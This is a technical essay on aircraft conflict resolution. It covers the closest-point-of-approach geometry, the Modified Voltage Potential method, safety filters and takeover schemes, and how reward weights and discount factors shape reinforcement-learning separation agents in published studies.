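# Safety layers, reward design and hybrid architectures for learned aircraft conflict resolution

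## Aircraft conflicts, geometric resolution and the places where safety can enter

Aircraft conflict resolution means changing an aircraft's heading, speed or altitude in time to keep it a required distance from other aircraft. In controlled airspace, a human controller follows a sector on radar and instructs the pilots. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied moving this task to the aircraft themselves, partly because one controller can follow only a limited number of aircraft, which limits traffic in a sector, and more recently because forecast drone traffic far exceeds what controllers could manage. Some proposed methods are geometric and compute an evasive manoeuvre directly from the positions and velocities of the aircraft involved. Others use a neural network, which engineers train by reinforcement learning on simulated traffic until its manoeuvres keep the simulated aircraft apart.

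Anyone can work out on paper which encounters a geometric method resolves. A trained network can't be checked this way because its output depends on thousands of adjusted weights, and good results in simulation don't establish what it will output in an encounter unlike those it trained on. Ribeiro (2023), in *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, called for safeguards against unsafe actions in situations for which the method lacks sufficient knowledge. Engineers have since built several different kinds of safeguard, each of which raises the question of how much the network still contributes once the safeguard limits what the aircraft may do.

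### Conflicts, losses of separation and collisions

A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are closer than both the horizontal and vertical minimum distances at the same time. For airliners under radar coverage, these minimums are typically 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. They can be pictured as a protected zone around each aircraft that no other aircraft should enter.

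*Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance* (Hoekstra, 2002), a summary of work at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, defines a conflict as a predicted loss of separation. The prediction covers a chosen look-ahead time, so the number of conflicts in a simulation depends on that time. Hoekstra used five minutes for airliners. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) used 15 seconds for drones with a 50-metre protected zone. *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2022) used 300 seconds for drones with the same protected zone, because its geometric method performed best with that value in the simulated airspace. Conflict counts based on such different look-ahead times are not comparable.

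A near mid-air collision is a much closer approach than a loss of separation, commonly defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The separation minimum of five nautical miles is about sixty times 500 feet, so a system can regularly lose separation without having any near mid-air collisions.

The two thresholds correspond to two functions. Tactical conflict resolution is meant to maintain separation, using modest turns or speed changes minutes ahead. Last-resort collision avoidance acts in the final tens of seconds, when separation is already failing, and is meant only to prevent contact. On airliners, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) does this by instructing the pilots to climb or descend. In Hoekstra's design, TCAS is the backup to the tactical resolver for the rare case in which performance limits, weather and restricted airspace rule out every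 tactical manoeuvre.

### The closest point of approach

The simplest way to predict a conflict is to assume that both aircraft will hold their present velocity. Call the aircraft doing the calculation the ownship and the other one the intruder. Let $\mathbf{x}_{rel}$ be the vector from the ownship to the intruder, and $\mathbf{V}_{rel}$ the ownship's velocity minus the intruder's. After a time $t$ the vector between them is $\mathbf{x}_{rel} - \mathbf{V}_{rel}\,t$. Its squared length is a parabola in $t$, and the bottom of the parabola is the closest point of approach, or CPA:

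$$t_{CPA} = \frac{\mathbf{V}_{rel}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{rel}}{\|\mathbf{V}_{rel}\|^2}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_{CPA} = \mathbf{x}_{rel} - \mathbf{V}_{rel}\,t_{CPA}$$

If the length of $\mathbf{d}_{CPA}$ is smaller than the radius $R$ of the protected zone, the intruder will cross the zone, and by Pythagoras it enters at

$$t_{in} = t_{CPA} - \frac{\sqrt{R^2 - \|\mathbf{d}_{CPA}\|^2}}{\|\mathbf{V}_{rel}\|}$$

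The pair is in conflict when $t_{in}$ falls within the look-ahead time.

In a simple example, two airliners fly at the same altitude on opposite headings, each at 400 knots. They are 40 nautical miles apart along their tracks, and the intruder's track runs 2 miles to the right of the ownship's. They close at 800 knots, so they reach their closest approach after 40/800 of an hour, or 180 seconds, when they are 2 miles apart. The minimum separation is 5 miles, so a resolution must add at least 3 miles to that distance. Without one, the aircraft lose separation after about 159 seconds.

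The calculation uses no flight plans, so it does not account for a turn that the other crew intends to make in a minute. Hoekstra addressed this by proposing a traffic rule that no aircraft may change its velocity in a way that causes a conflict within the look-ahead time.

### From velocity obstacles to Modified Voltage Potential

A velocity obstacle is the set of all ownship velocities that lead to a loss of separation with a given intruder. The two lines from the ownship that just touch the intruder's protected zone bound a cone, and any relative velocity that points into this cone leads to a loss of separation. Shifting the cone by the intruder's velocity converts it from relative velocities to the ownship's own velocities, which gives the velocity obstacle. The ownship has to choose a velocity outside the velocity obstacles of all intruders.

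In the example, the line of sight to the intruder points 2.9 degrees to the right of the ownship's track, and the cone extends 7.2 degrees on either side of it. The relative velocity points straight ahead, inside the cone, and has to rotate 4.3 degrees left or 10 degrees right to leave it.

Modified Voltage Potential, MVP, is a rule for picking one velocity outside the obstacle. Martin Eby at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory devised the original, and Hoekstra adapted it for his study. The name comes from an analogy with electric charges, in which aircraft repel each other. The modification consists in letting the predicted positions at the closest approach repel each other, instead of the present ones. The steps, applied to the example, go as follows:

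1. Predict where both aircraft will be at the closest approach. The ownship will be 20 miles ahead of its present position, with the intruder 2 miles to its right.
2. Draw the vector from the intruder's predicted position to the ownship's and extend it to the edge of the intruder's protected zone. The missing piece, 3 miles to the left, is the avoidance vector.
3. Divide it by the time left. Three miles in 180 seconds is 60 knots.
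4. Add the result to the present velocity. Flying 400 knots forward and 60 knots to the left means a heading change of 8.5 degrees and a speed of about 404 knots.

This comes out very slightly short. The sideways component tilts the relative track, and along the tilted track the two aircraft pass at 4.99 miles. Rahman and colleagues give the formula with a factor $\varepsilon$ that prevents such grazing:

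$$\mathbf{dV} = -\,\frac{R/\varepsilon - \|\mathbf{d}_{CPA}\|}{t_{CPA}\,\|\mathbf{d}_{CPA}\|}\;\mathbf{d}_{CPA}, \qquad \varepsilon = \cos\!\left(\arcsin\frac{R}{\|\mathbf{x}_{rel}\|} - \arcsin\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_{CPA}\|}{\|\mathbf{x}_{rel}\|}\right)$$

(Their printed version lacks the minus sign. Without it, the push would point at the intruder when the relative position runs from ownship to intruder, which contradicts Hoekstra's description.) In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.997. The push grows to 60.3 knots, the heading change to 8.6 degrees and the closest approach to exactly 5 miles.

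The smallest velocity change that resolves the conflict is the perpendicular step to the edge of the velocity obstacle. In this encounter, that step is 60.1 knots and includes a slight reduction in speed. *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (2026) describes the MVP solution as this smallest change, which is not strictly correct. The difference between the two is negligible here but matters more when the measurements are noisy.

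The less time is available, the larger the manoeuvre must be. With five minutes to the closest approach, the same 3 miles would require a turn of about 5 degrees, and with one minute, about 25 degrees. Hoekstra found that an exact head-on encounter at cruise speed needs a look-ahead of roughly three minutes to keep the turn comfortable for passengers, so the example is close to that limit.

In Hoekstra's description, each aircraft computes the full manoeuvre as if the other will keep flying straight, rather than dividing the 3 miles with it in advance. The geometry pushes them in opposite directions, so both start turning left without communicating. As soon as the conflict disappears, each may keep the heading it has reached. In the example, this happens after both have turned about 4.3 degrees, half of what each had computed. Researchers call this implicit coordination. It is deliberately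 redundant, so that if the intruder does nothing because its equipment has failed or its crew is busy, the ownship continues to 8.6 degrees and resolves the conflict alone.

In an exact head-on encounter, $\mathbf{d}_{CPA}$ is zero and has no direction, so Hoekstra's version advises both aircraft to turn right. An aircraft returns to its original velocity once it has passed the closest point of approach and returning would not create a new conflict.

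With several intruders, MVP computes one avoidance vector per pair and adds them up. Vectors for intruders on opposite sides can largely cancel, so the sum may not resolve either conflict. Ribeiro describes a related weakness at high traffic densities, where aircraft avoiding one another change trajectory in ways that no pairwise rule accounts for. This limitation of pairwise rules is the main reason to try a learned method.

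### The same encounter as a learning problem

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each step. Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*, set out the standard formulation, a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The policy maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards

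$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, r_{t+i}\right]$$

In the drone simulations of Ribeiro and colleagues, the state contains the ownship's heading, speed and bearing to its destination. It also contains each of the four nearest aircraft's current distance and relative heading, the time to the closest approach and the distance at that point. For the two airliners, the last two values would be 180 seconds and 2 miles. Every second, an action changes the heading by up to 15 degrees and the speed by up to 5 metres per second. In one variant it also changes the vertical speed. The reward is −1 for every loss of separation anywhere in the simulation during the last step. The policy is a neural network with no built-in avoidance vector, so it has to learn in training to connect "2 miles in 180 seconds" with "turn left".

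The discount factor is easy to overlook, but it affects how early the agent turns. In the example, the loss of separation is 159 seconds ahead. With one-second steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 1 at that time counts as 0.20 when the agent chooses its action. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts as practically nothing, so the agent has no incentive to turn until the intruder is near.

A second difficulty is that many aircraft act at once. If they all learn together, each agent's surroundings keep changing for reasons unconnected with its own actions. A common compromise is to train centrally and execute locally. Ribeiro and colleagues gave every aircraft the same policy, which acted on that aircraft's own observations, and based the training reward on losses of separation among all aircraft. Conflicts also have to be frequent enough to learn from. Hoekstra found about one conflict per aircraft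 per hour in a simulation of busy Western European traffic flying direct routes. The drone training scenarios contained around 1,000 conflicts in 20 minutes with no resolution method active.

Many of these experiments run in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek built it so that researchers could share scenarios and compare results (*BlueSky ATC Simulator Project*, 2016). It is used for both learned and geometric methods. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), for instance, used it for fast-time tests of learned tactical deconfliction in air-taxi traffic.

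The trained agent of Ribeiro and colleagues resolved 99.7% of conflicts using only heading and speed changes, but it still lost separation more often than MVP under the same restriction. It had also learned to turn right in nearly every encounter, wherever the intruder was. This works as a convention because every aircraft follows it, but it is inefficient. In the head-on example, two aircraft that both turn right must first cross each other's track, so each must turn about 10 degrees when 4.3 would be enough. Ribeiro and colleagues had not asked for this behaviour, and they attribute it to a local optimum that arose partly by chance from how training started.

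### Where safety can enter

A designer who wants more than good average performance can intervene at six points between the start of training and the manoeuvre the aircraft flies. Some of these interventions shape average behaviour, while others rule out certain behaviours.

The most obvious place to add safety is the reward, where the designer can raise the penalty for a loss of separation or add smaller penalties for near approaches. But training maximises expected reward, so the best policy may still allow some losses. Suppose that the penalty is 1 for a loss and 0.002 for a detour, and that preventing the last loss in a thousand encounters would take a detour in every one of them. The average penalty per encounter is 0.001 with the loss and 0.002 with the detours, so the best policy accepts the loss. A higher penalty for losses shifts the balance and may well make them very rare, but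 it does not make them impossible.

A constraint on training takes safety out of this trade. Constrained reinforcement learning gives losses of separation their own cost $c$ and searches for

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

Savings in fuel or time can no longer justify a cost above $d$. But the limit applies to an average over the traffic that the training simulator produces. A limit of one loss of separation per thousand encounters permits a thousand losses in a million encounters, and it doesn't restrict which encounters they occur in.

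Restricting the action set rules out particular commands, but it does not necessarily prevent a loss of separation. An agent that can choose only among three speeds will never order a violent turn. In the head-on example, however, changing speed moves neither aircraft off its track, so they pass at 2 miles whatever the agent selects. The restriction has removed turning, the only horizontal remedy. A restriction that depends on the situation does better. An action mask, which removes manoeuvres before the policy chooses, could delete every heading that lies inside a velocity obstacle. Hoekstra's cockpit display gave pilots similar information, with bands marking the track angles and speeds that would cause a conflict within the look-ahead time.

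The designer can also let the network set the inputs of a geometric method, such as MVP's look-ahead time, and have the method compute the manoeuvre. For a single intruder, this prevents a turn in the wrong direction, but the network can still set a look-ahead time too short to leave room for the turn.

A safety filter tests the finished command against a constraint and replaces a command that fails with the nearest one that passes. The constraint is sometimes a barrier function, which measures the remaining margin and must not fall below zero. In the example, a filter with the velocity obstacle as its constraint would widen a proposed left turn of 3 degrees to about 8.6 degrees and leave a turn of 12 degrees unchanged. As long as some permissible command exists, the filter rules out every command that violates the constraint.

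In a full takeover, a monitor that detects trouble transfers control of the aircraft from the network to a fallback, which may be MVP itself. Safety then depends on the fallback. If the monitor fails to trigger, the network stays in control without protection.

### What a guarantee depends on

A mask, filter or takeover can support the claim that separation holds whatever the network outputs, as long as the aircraft, the sensors and the other traffic behave as the model assumes. Engineers call this safety by construction. It is a much stronger claim than good average performance because it covers even a badly trained network. However, it depends on those assumptions, and the head-on example shows how easily each one can fail.

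MVP's calculation assumes that the aircraft reaches its new velocity instantly. Ribeiro gives turn rates of 1.5 to 1.7 degrees per second for a simulated Boeing 747-400, so a turn of 8.6 degrees takes five or six seconds. The aircraft moves less far sideways in those seconds than MVP assumes, which reduces the closest approach to about 4.95 miles unless the resolver recomputes during the turn. This small error is easily remedied by detecting and resolving conflicts with a protected zone slightly larger than the real minimum, as Hoekstra's system does.

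The effect of sensor errors grows with the look-ahead time. If the intruder's reported track is wrong by one degree, its predicted position three minutes later is wrong by about a third of a mile. The errors can be larger relative to the protected zone for drones. Rahman and colleagues use a protected zone of 50 metres, and the accuracy classes they list for the planned European position broadcast include one of 30 metres. In their simulations, an intruder due to enter the zone exactly at the look-ahead limit had a less than one-half chance of being detected in a single update. Updates arrive every second, so a conflict missed in one update may still be detected in a later one. MVP also performed better under noise than the smallest-step method, because it keeps pushing the predicted closest approach outward. Rahman and colleagues propose tuning the look-ahead and the protected zone to a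 target level of safety, which would replace the absolute guarantee with a stated probability.

The model of the other traffic is probably the weakest of the three. MVP's fail-safe covers an intruder that flies straight on, but not one that turns the wrong way. If the intruder in the example turns 8.6 degrees to its right while the ownship turns 8.6 degrees to its left, both drift sideways in the same direction at the same speed, and they pass at 2 miles, as they would have if neither had turned. Hoekstra's traffic rule is meant to exclude such cases, but any proof that relies on it assumes that everyone obeys it.

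A recent comparison gives an idea of how much the traffic model matters. *iFly in BlueSky* (van Baardwijk, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, compared MVP with A3, a method in which aircraft broadcast their planned trajectories. A3 had substantially fewer conflicts and losses of separation at all three traffic densities, but when it did lose separation, the intrusions were larger than under MVP. The broadcast plans may not explain the whole gap in conflicts and losses of separation because, among other differences between the methods, A3 resolves conflicts on both a medium and a short time horizon.

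## Reward weights in agents that issue speed and altitude advisories

Changing the reward is the easiest way to make a learned resolver safer, because the designer only has to pick different numbers before training starts. A line of research that began at Iowa State University in 2019 shows the effects of those numbers clearly. Every few seconds, its agents advise each aircraft to slow down, speed up or keep its speed, or, in one later version, to climb or descend. The aircraft stay on their routes, so the agents have to keep them apart at crossings and merging points mostly by controlling when they arrive.

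### The rewards, 2019 to 2023

Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, simulated 30 Boeing 747-400s entering a sector at random intervals. In one scenario three routes crossed at two points, and in the other two routes merged. Every 12 seconds, a neural network shared by all aircraft chose the minimum cruise speed, the maximum cruise speed or the current speed for each of them. With $d$ as the distance in nautical miles to the closest aircraft, each aircraft received

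$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } d < 3 \\ -0.1 + 0.005\,d & \text{if } 3 \le d < 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The middle line is a graded penalty. It starts at 0.05 when another aircraft comes within 10 miles and grows to 0.085 at 3 miles, where the full penalty takes over. (Brittain and Wei call an approach below 3 miles a conflict, although the aircraft have then already lost separation.)

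In 200 test runs, an average of 29.99 of the 30 aircraft left the crossing scenario without a loss of separation, and all 30 did so in the merging scenario. The standard deviation of 0.141 is consistent with one pair losing separation in a single run. The "safety guarantee" in the abstract is a success rate in simulation. Even if none of the 200 runs had failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

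Nothing in this reward discourages speed changes. Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020), in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, therefore subtracted a further 0.001 for every advisory other than "hold". They also gave the agent an attention network, which learns how much weight each surrounding aircraft deserves, so the designer no longer has to decide how many neighbours to include. (Their printed coefficient for the graded term is 0.05, not 0.005. That would turn the penalty into a reward of up to 0.4 for flying just under 10 miles from another aircraft, so it is presumably a misprint.)

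In three sectors with Airbus A320s, the new agent got an average of 29.99, 30 and 30 out of 30 aircraft through without a loss of separation. It also changed speeds much less often than the group's previous agent, which had no penalty for speed changes. But the two agents also used different networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

The next version moved from airliners to air taxis. Brittain, Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *AAM-Gym*, presented a simulation testbed from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and tried it on a corridor task built from New York's helicopter routes. An air taxi can slow down far more than an airliner, so an agent could avoid trouble by leaving aircraft hanging in the air. To discourage this, the reward has a charge for every time step. With $d$ now in metres,

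$$r = r_{sep}(d) - 0.001\,[\text{speed change}] - 0.001, \qquad r_{sep}(d) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } d < 150 \\ -1 + 0.0003\,d & \text{if } 150 \le d < 3000 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The term in square brackets is 1 if the agent changes the speed and 0 if it doesn't. A slow aircraft spends more steps in the air, so it receives the last penalty more often.

The main measure was the risk ratio, the number of near mid-air collisions with the agent divided by the number without any separation system. The best of three agents reached 0.0107 on the training scenario, which had 100 aircraft in 25 minutes. On an unseen scenario with 678 aircraft in five hours, its ratio was 0.4875, so it prevented only about half of the near-collisions. For approaches below 450 metres, the ratios were 0.50 on the training scenario and 0.72 on the unseen one. The evidence on delay is indirect. The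 best agent completed more training runs in 100 hours than the others, and Brittain and colleagues concluded from this that its aircraft spent less time holding.

*Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2023) adds altitude changes to the agent's actions. The agent acts every four seconds and can move aircraft between five stacked lanes. The penalties are 1 for a near-collision, 0.001 for a speed change, 0.01 for a climb or descent, and 0.001 per step. The graded term is $-0.1 + 0.0001\,d$ up to 3,280 feet. This only makes sense if $d$ is in metres, so that the penalty shrinks to zero at that distance.

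This agent had a lower risk ratio than an extended version of the 2020 agent at every fleet size tested. The ratio fell to 0.05 when at least 95% of the aircraft used the policy, but the older method did better when 75% or fewer did. Most of the actions the agent selected kept the current speed or altitude. Brittain and colleagues attribute the share of "speed up" advisories to the step penalty, which encourages finishing the route quickly.

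### What an advisory has to be worth

These weights fix an exchange rate between safety and smooth flight. Suppose that an advisory costs $c$, a collision costs $P$, and the advisory lowers the probability of a collision by $\Delta p$. It raises the expected reward only if

$$\Delta p \cdot P > c$$

With a penalty of 1 for a collision and 0.001 for a speed change, an advisory raises the expected reward only if it cuts the collision probability by more than 0.001. One collision carries the same penalty as 1,000 speed changes. With the 2023 agent's penalty of 0.01, it carries the same penalty as 100 climbs or descents.

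Nobody derived these rates from fuel costs or passenger discomfort. The 2020 paper requires only that the penalty for a speed change be much smaller than the coefficient of 0.1 in the graded penalty. That may be enough for training to work, but it means the acceptable risk per advisory is a by-product of tuning.

The graded penalty also determines how much extra distance offsets a speed change. In AAM-Gym, each additional metre from the closest aircraft reduces the penalty by 0.0003 per step, so an extra 3.3 metres for a single step is enough to offset the penalty for a speed change.

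| Agent and advisory | Charge | Number of advisories equal to a penalty of 1 | Extra distance, held for one step, that repays one advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, speed | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres) |
| AAM-Gym, speed | 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.3 metres |
| 2023, speed | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 metres |
| 2023, altitude | 0.01 | 100 | 100 metres |

The last column applies only inside the graded band, and it overstates the penalty's effect because a speed change usually alters the distance for many steps. The same penalty of 0.001 is therefore the only reward term that matters for an airliner with no other aircraft within 10 miles, but it hardly matters for an air taxi in a busy corridor, where another aircraft is nearly always within three kilometres.

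The AAM-Gym weights also penalise a near-collision only slightly more than staying just outside the threshold. The graded penalty at 151 metres is 0.955 and the near-collision penalty at 149 metres is 1, a difference of 0.045. For the 2019 agent, the penalty jumped from 0.085 to 1 at its own limit. In effect, the AAM-Gym reward encourages the agent to keep aircraft three kilometres apart, and near-collisions become rarer as a side effect.

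### How far ahead the penalty still counts

The calculation so far treats the collision as immediate. With discounting, the condition for a collision $k$ steps ahead becomes

$$\Delta p \cdot \gamma^k P > c$$

The 2019, 2020 and 2023 agents all used $\gamma = 0.99$. The agents in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026), which act every second, used the same value. A factor of 0.99 per step discounts future rewards at a different rate per second when the steps differ in length.

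| Decision step | Weight of a penalty 1 minute ahead | Weight 5 minutes ahead | Cut in probability that repays a charge of 0.001, 5 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds (2019 and 2020) | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.0013 |
| 4 seconds (2023) | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.0021 |
| 1 second (Aziz and Wei) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.020 |

Aziz and Wei don't penalize speed changes, so the last entry shows how their discounting would affect such a penalty. If a designer shortens the decision step to make the agent more responsive but leaves the discount factor unchanged, early action becomes about 16 times harder to justify when a conflict is five minutes away.

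This matters more for speed advisories than for turns, because speed changes take a long time to work. An aircraft that flies 20 knots slower than planned takes nine minutes to fall back 3 nautical miles. A penalty nine minutes ahead keeps 64% of its weight with 12-second steps, but only 0.4% with one-second steps. The final penalty alone therefore gives an agent with one-second steps almost no reason to start such a manoeuvre. A graded penalty can supply the earlier signal it needs.

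### Safety against delay in two systems from 2026

Aziz and Wei's reward penalizes a predicted loss of separation before it happens. Their agent adjusts the speed of hover-capable air taxis in steps of 5 knots. When no loss of separation is predicted within a look-ahead time $L$, the aircraft receives a positive reward that grows as it nears its desired speed. When one is predicted, the aircraft instead receives a penalty proportional to $1 - T/L$, where $T$ is the time left until the loss. Inside the protected zone, a further penalty grows as the aircraft get closer. A near-collision carries a penalty of 100, and the simulator removes the aircraft involved.

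This grading is more sensible than one based on distance alone, because two aircraft that fly apart after passing each other are no longer penalized for being close. It also makes it harder to see how much speed reward offsets a given penalty. If the speed reward has a maximum of 1 per second, flying at the desired speed forever is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, the same as the near-collision penalty. The returns of 75 to 83 at the end of training are consistent with a maximum of about 1.

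Aziz and Wei trained networks with one, two and three layers on this reward and tested each on the training sector and three unfamiliar ones. The three-layer network kept aircraft within 10 knots of their desired speed 72% of the time, with 0.037 near-collisions per run. The figures were 65% and 0.001 for the two-layer network, and 70% and 0.002 for the one-layer network. This looks like a trade-off between keeping to the desired speed and avoiding near-collisions. Aziz and Wei suggest that the deeper networks may have over-optimised the frequent speed reward, or may have needed more training.

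The two-layer network had the fewest near-collisions but the most time in loss of separation, about 1,150 seconds per run compared with 680 for the one-layer network. The reward weights were the same for every network, so these differences come from the networks and their training.

Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied two delivery companies whose drones share four routes over a suburb of Dallas. Each company trains its own network. With $d$ in metres and a decision every three seconds, each drone pays 1 below 100 metres, and then leaves the simulation. Between 100 and 500 metres it pays $0.1\,(500-d)/400$. The smaller terms are as follows:

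- 0.0001 for any advisory other than "hold", and 0.00001 for an advisory that differs from the previous one
- 0.001 for flying within 5.14 metres per second of the minimum speed, which is zero, and 0.0001 for flying within 2.57 metres per second of the maximum
- 0.0001 for every step, and 1 for still being in the air after 18 minutes
- a bonus of 0.1 for arriving.

With 20 drones of two unequal types, two learned fleets had 0.22 near-collisions per run, compared with 0.77 for two fleets that followed hand-written rules. With identical drones, the figures were 0.30 and 0.53. But the learned fleets' missions took longer on average, by 23% and 25% with the unequal drones and by nearly 50% with the identical ones.

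The weights explain why. An extra minute in the air is 20 steps and lowers a drone's reward by 0.002. A near-collision lowers it by 1.1, counting the lost bonus. Without discounting or a time limit, a drone could fly for 550 extra minutes before the delay penalty matched that of a near-collision. Delay carries almost no penalty before the 18th minute, unless the drone flies very slowly, but at the 18th minute the penalty rises to nearly that of a near-collision. Judging by average reward, Sharifi and colleagues call the learned pair more efficient than the rule-based one, but it is less efficient by flight time.

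Another of their results shows that the average reward can be misleading. When one learned fleet shared the airspace with a rule-based fleet of weaker drones, near-collisions fell to 0.006 per run and both fleets finished sooner than when both were learned, yet the average reward was lower (−0.00176 against −0.00141). The paper attributes the lower reward to the rule-based fleet's inefficient speed changes. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, that can't be the whole explanation, because the two penalties on advisories add up to at most 0.00011, which is less than the difference in reward. A more likely cause is the penalty for flying within 500 metres of another drone, which can reach 0.1 per step.

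Isolating the effect of the weights would require training the same agent under many sets of weights and plotting losses of separation against delay. None of the papers on these speed-advisory agents includes this test. Without it, we can't say how much delay halving the near-collisions would add, or whether the learned drones' extra minutes improved safety at all. The mixed pairing suggests that some of those minutes did not. We also can't rank the six rewards, because traffic, aircraft, networks and separation limits changed along with the weights.

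### Manoeuvring all the time, or not at all

If the reward includes no penalty for speed changes, slowing down, speeding up and holding speed all earn the same reward when no other aircraft are nearby, and the network may output any of them. Most training algorithms add a small bonus for random choices to keep the agent exploring, which pushes the probabilities of these three advisories towards equality. If they became equally likely, the agent would advise a speed change two-thirds of the time.

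A penalty has to be large compared with this bonus to have much effect. If the bonus has weight $\beta$ and holding earns $c$ more reward, training leads to odds of roughly $e^{c/\beta}$ in favour of holding. The 2020 agent used $c = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.0001$, giving odds of about 22,000 to 1. Sharifi and colleagues used $c = 0.00011$ and $\beta = 0.001$, giving odds of about 1.1 to 1. Unless their training rescales the rewards, their penalty for speed changes is probably too small to discourage them much.

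Some manoeuvres outside a conflict do serve a purpose, though. *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, a Delft study by Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues, examines when trained agents act and when they stay idle. The agents are drones that climb or descend through a layered urban airspace while all other traffic cruises straight ahead. They receive a reward of +1 for reaching the target layer, −1 for a loss of separation and 0 otherwise. They choose an action every 1.5 seconds, whereas MVP, the comparison method, acts only when there is a conflict.

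Groot and colleagues trained four agents with different controls and mapped their average actions against the time and distance of the closest approach. The agent that controlled only vertical speed had two distinct behaviours, separated by a sharp boundary at a predicted distance of 50 metres, the radius of the protected zone. The agents that could also change horizontal speed or heading showed no such boundary and manoeuvred whether or not there was a conflict.

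Groot and colleagues find this interesting because the reward gives the agents no incentive to change course when there is no conflict. They connect the behaviour with a drop in secondary conflicts, which arise from resolving earlier ones, compared with the geometric methods. The agents seem to avoid situations that would later become conflicts. The reward doesn't penalise manoeuvres either, so some of the changes could be aimless. A penalty per manoeuvre would suppress aimless changes, but also any preventive change that lowers the risk by less than the penalty.

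The Delft reward implicitly penalizes delay. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, reaching the target layer one step later reduces the value of the +1 reward by 1%. This is a penalty of about 0.01 per step, ten times the explicit one in AAM-Gym.

The opposite failure is inaction, which happens for the same reason that the best policy can accept a rare loss to avoid many detours. If one encounter in 2,000 ends in a near-collision and the agent can't tell which, a speed change lowers the probability by at most 0.0005 but incurs a penalty of 0.001, so a perfectly trained agent always holds its speed. With better information, the same weights could favor acting. If the agent could narrow the danger down to one encounter in ten, a speed change in those encounters would lower the probability by 0.005, which outweighs the penalty.

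Rare losses of separation also make it hard to learn a manoeuvre that is worthwhile. Suppose the true probability of a loss is 0.002, so that the speed change has a net benefit of 0.001. The agent receives the penalty for changing speed every time but the benefit only once in 500 encounters. It takes about 2,000 encounters for the random variation in the average penalty to shrink to the size of the net benefit. By then, the agent may have settled on holding and stopped trying anything else. The order was reversed in dense traffic, where the AAM-Gym agents first learned to keep apart, which produced large jumps in reward, and only then learned to reduce speed changes and holding.

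Aircraft that can hover have a third way to fail, by waiting indefinitely. A penalty of 0.001 per step, continued forever and discounted at 0.99, adds up to $0.001/(1 - 0.99) = 0.1$, so the total penalty for delay never exceeds a tenth of the penalty for a near-collision. An agent that estimates more than a 10% chance of an imminent near-collision at the next crossing, and cannot lower it, gets a higher expected return by never going there. This may be why both papers from 2026 also set hard time limits. Aziz and Wei remove any aircraft that is 20 minutes late, and Sharifi and colleagues end the flight after 18 minutes.

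### Sparse or graded, individual or shared

A sparse reward like the Delft one penalises only the event the designer wants to avoid, whereas a graded penalty also applies at distances the rules allow, which can change which behaviour earns the highest reward. Under the 2019 weights, an aircraft that follows another at a legal 5 miles for ten minutes receives a penalty of 0.075 fifty times, for a total of 3.75. A loss of separation that lasts one step incurs a penalty of only 1. If an aircraft could overtake with a brief loss of separation and then pull away, it would earn a higher reward by overtaking.

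A designer can add guidance without this side effect by choosing any function $\Phi$ of the state, such as the present distance to the nearest aircraft, and adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the flight, these terms cancel except for the starting value, which the agent can't influence, so the best policy stays the same. None of the graded penalties described here has this form. They penalize every step spent close to another aircraft, so they alter the goal.

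The other design choice is which aircraft to penalize when two lose separation. Brittain and Wei's reward penalizes only those two, while Ribeiro and colleagues' reward penalizes all aircraft.

An aircraft with an individual reward does not count the penalties that its actions cause for others. A loss of separation gives each of the two aircraft involved a penalty of 1, but an aircraft deciding whether to change speed considers only its own penalty. It changes speed if this lowers the probability of a loss by more than 0.001, whereas a reduction of more than 0.0005 would be enough to improve the combined reward of the two. If an aircraft slows down and pushes the one behind it into a conflict with a third, it receives no penalty for that conflict as long as it maintains its own separation.

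Brittain and Wei argue that training a single network on the experience of all aircraft encourages cooperation. Every aircraft then follows the same policy, which makes its behavior easier to anticipate. But the reward for each advisory still depends only on what happens afterwards to the aircraft that received it.

A shared reward counts harm to every aircraft but makes it harder to tell which agent's advisories caused it. If two of 30 aircraft lose separation, the other 28 receive the same penalty, even though their advisories did not contribute to the loss. The learning algorithm has to average out this noise, which increases with the number of aircraft.

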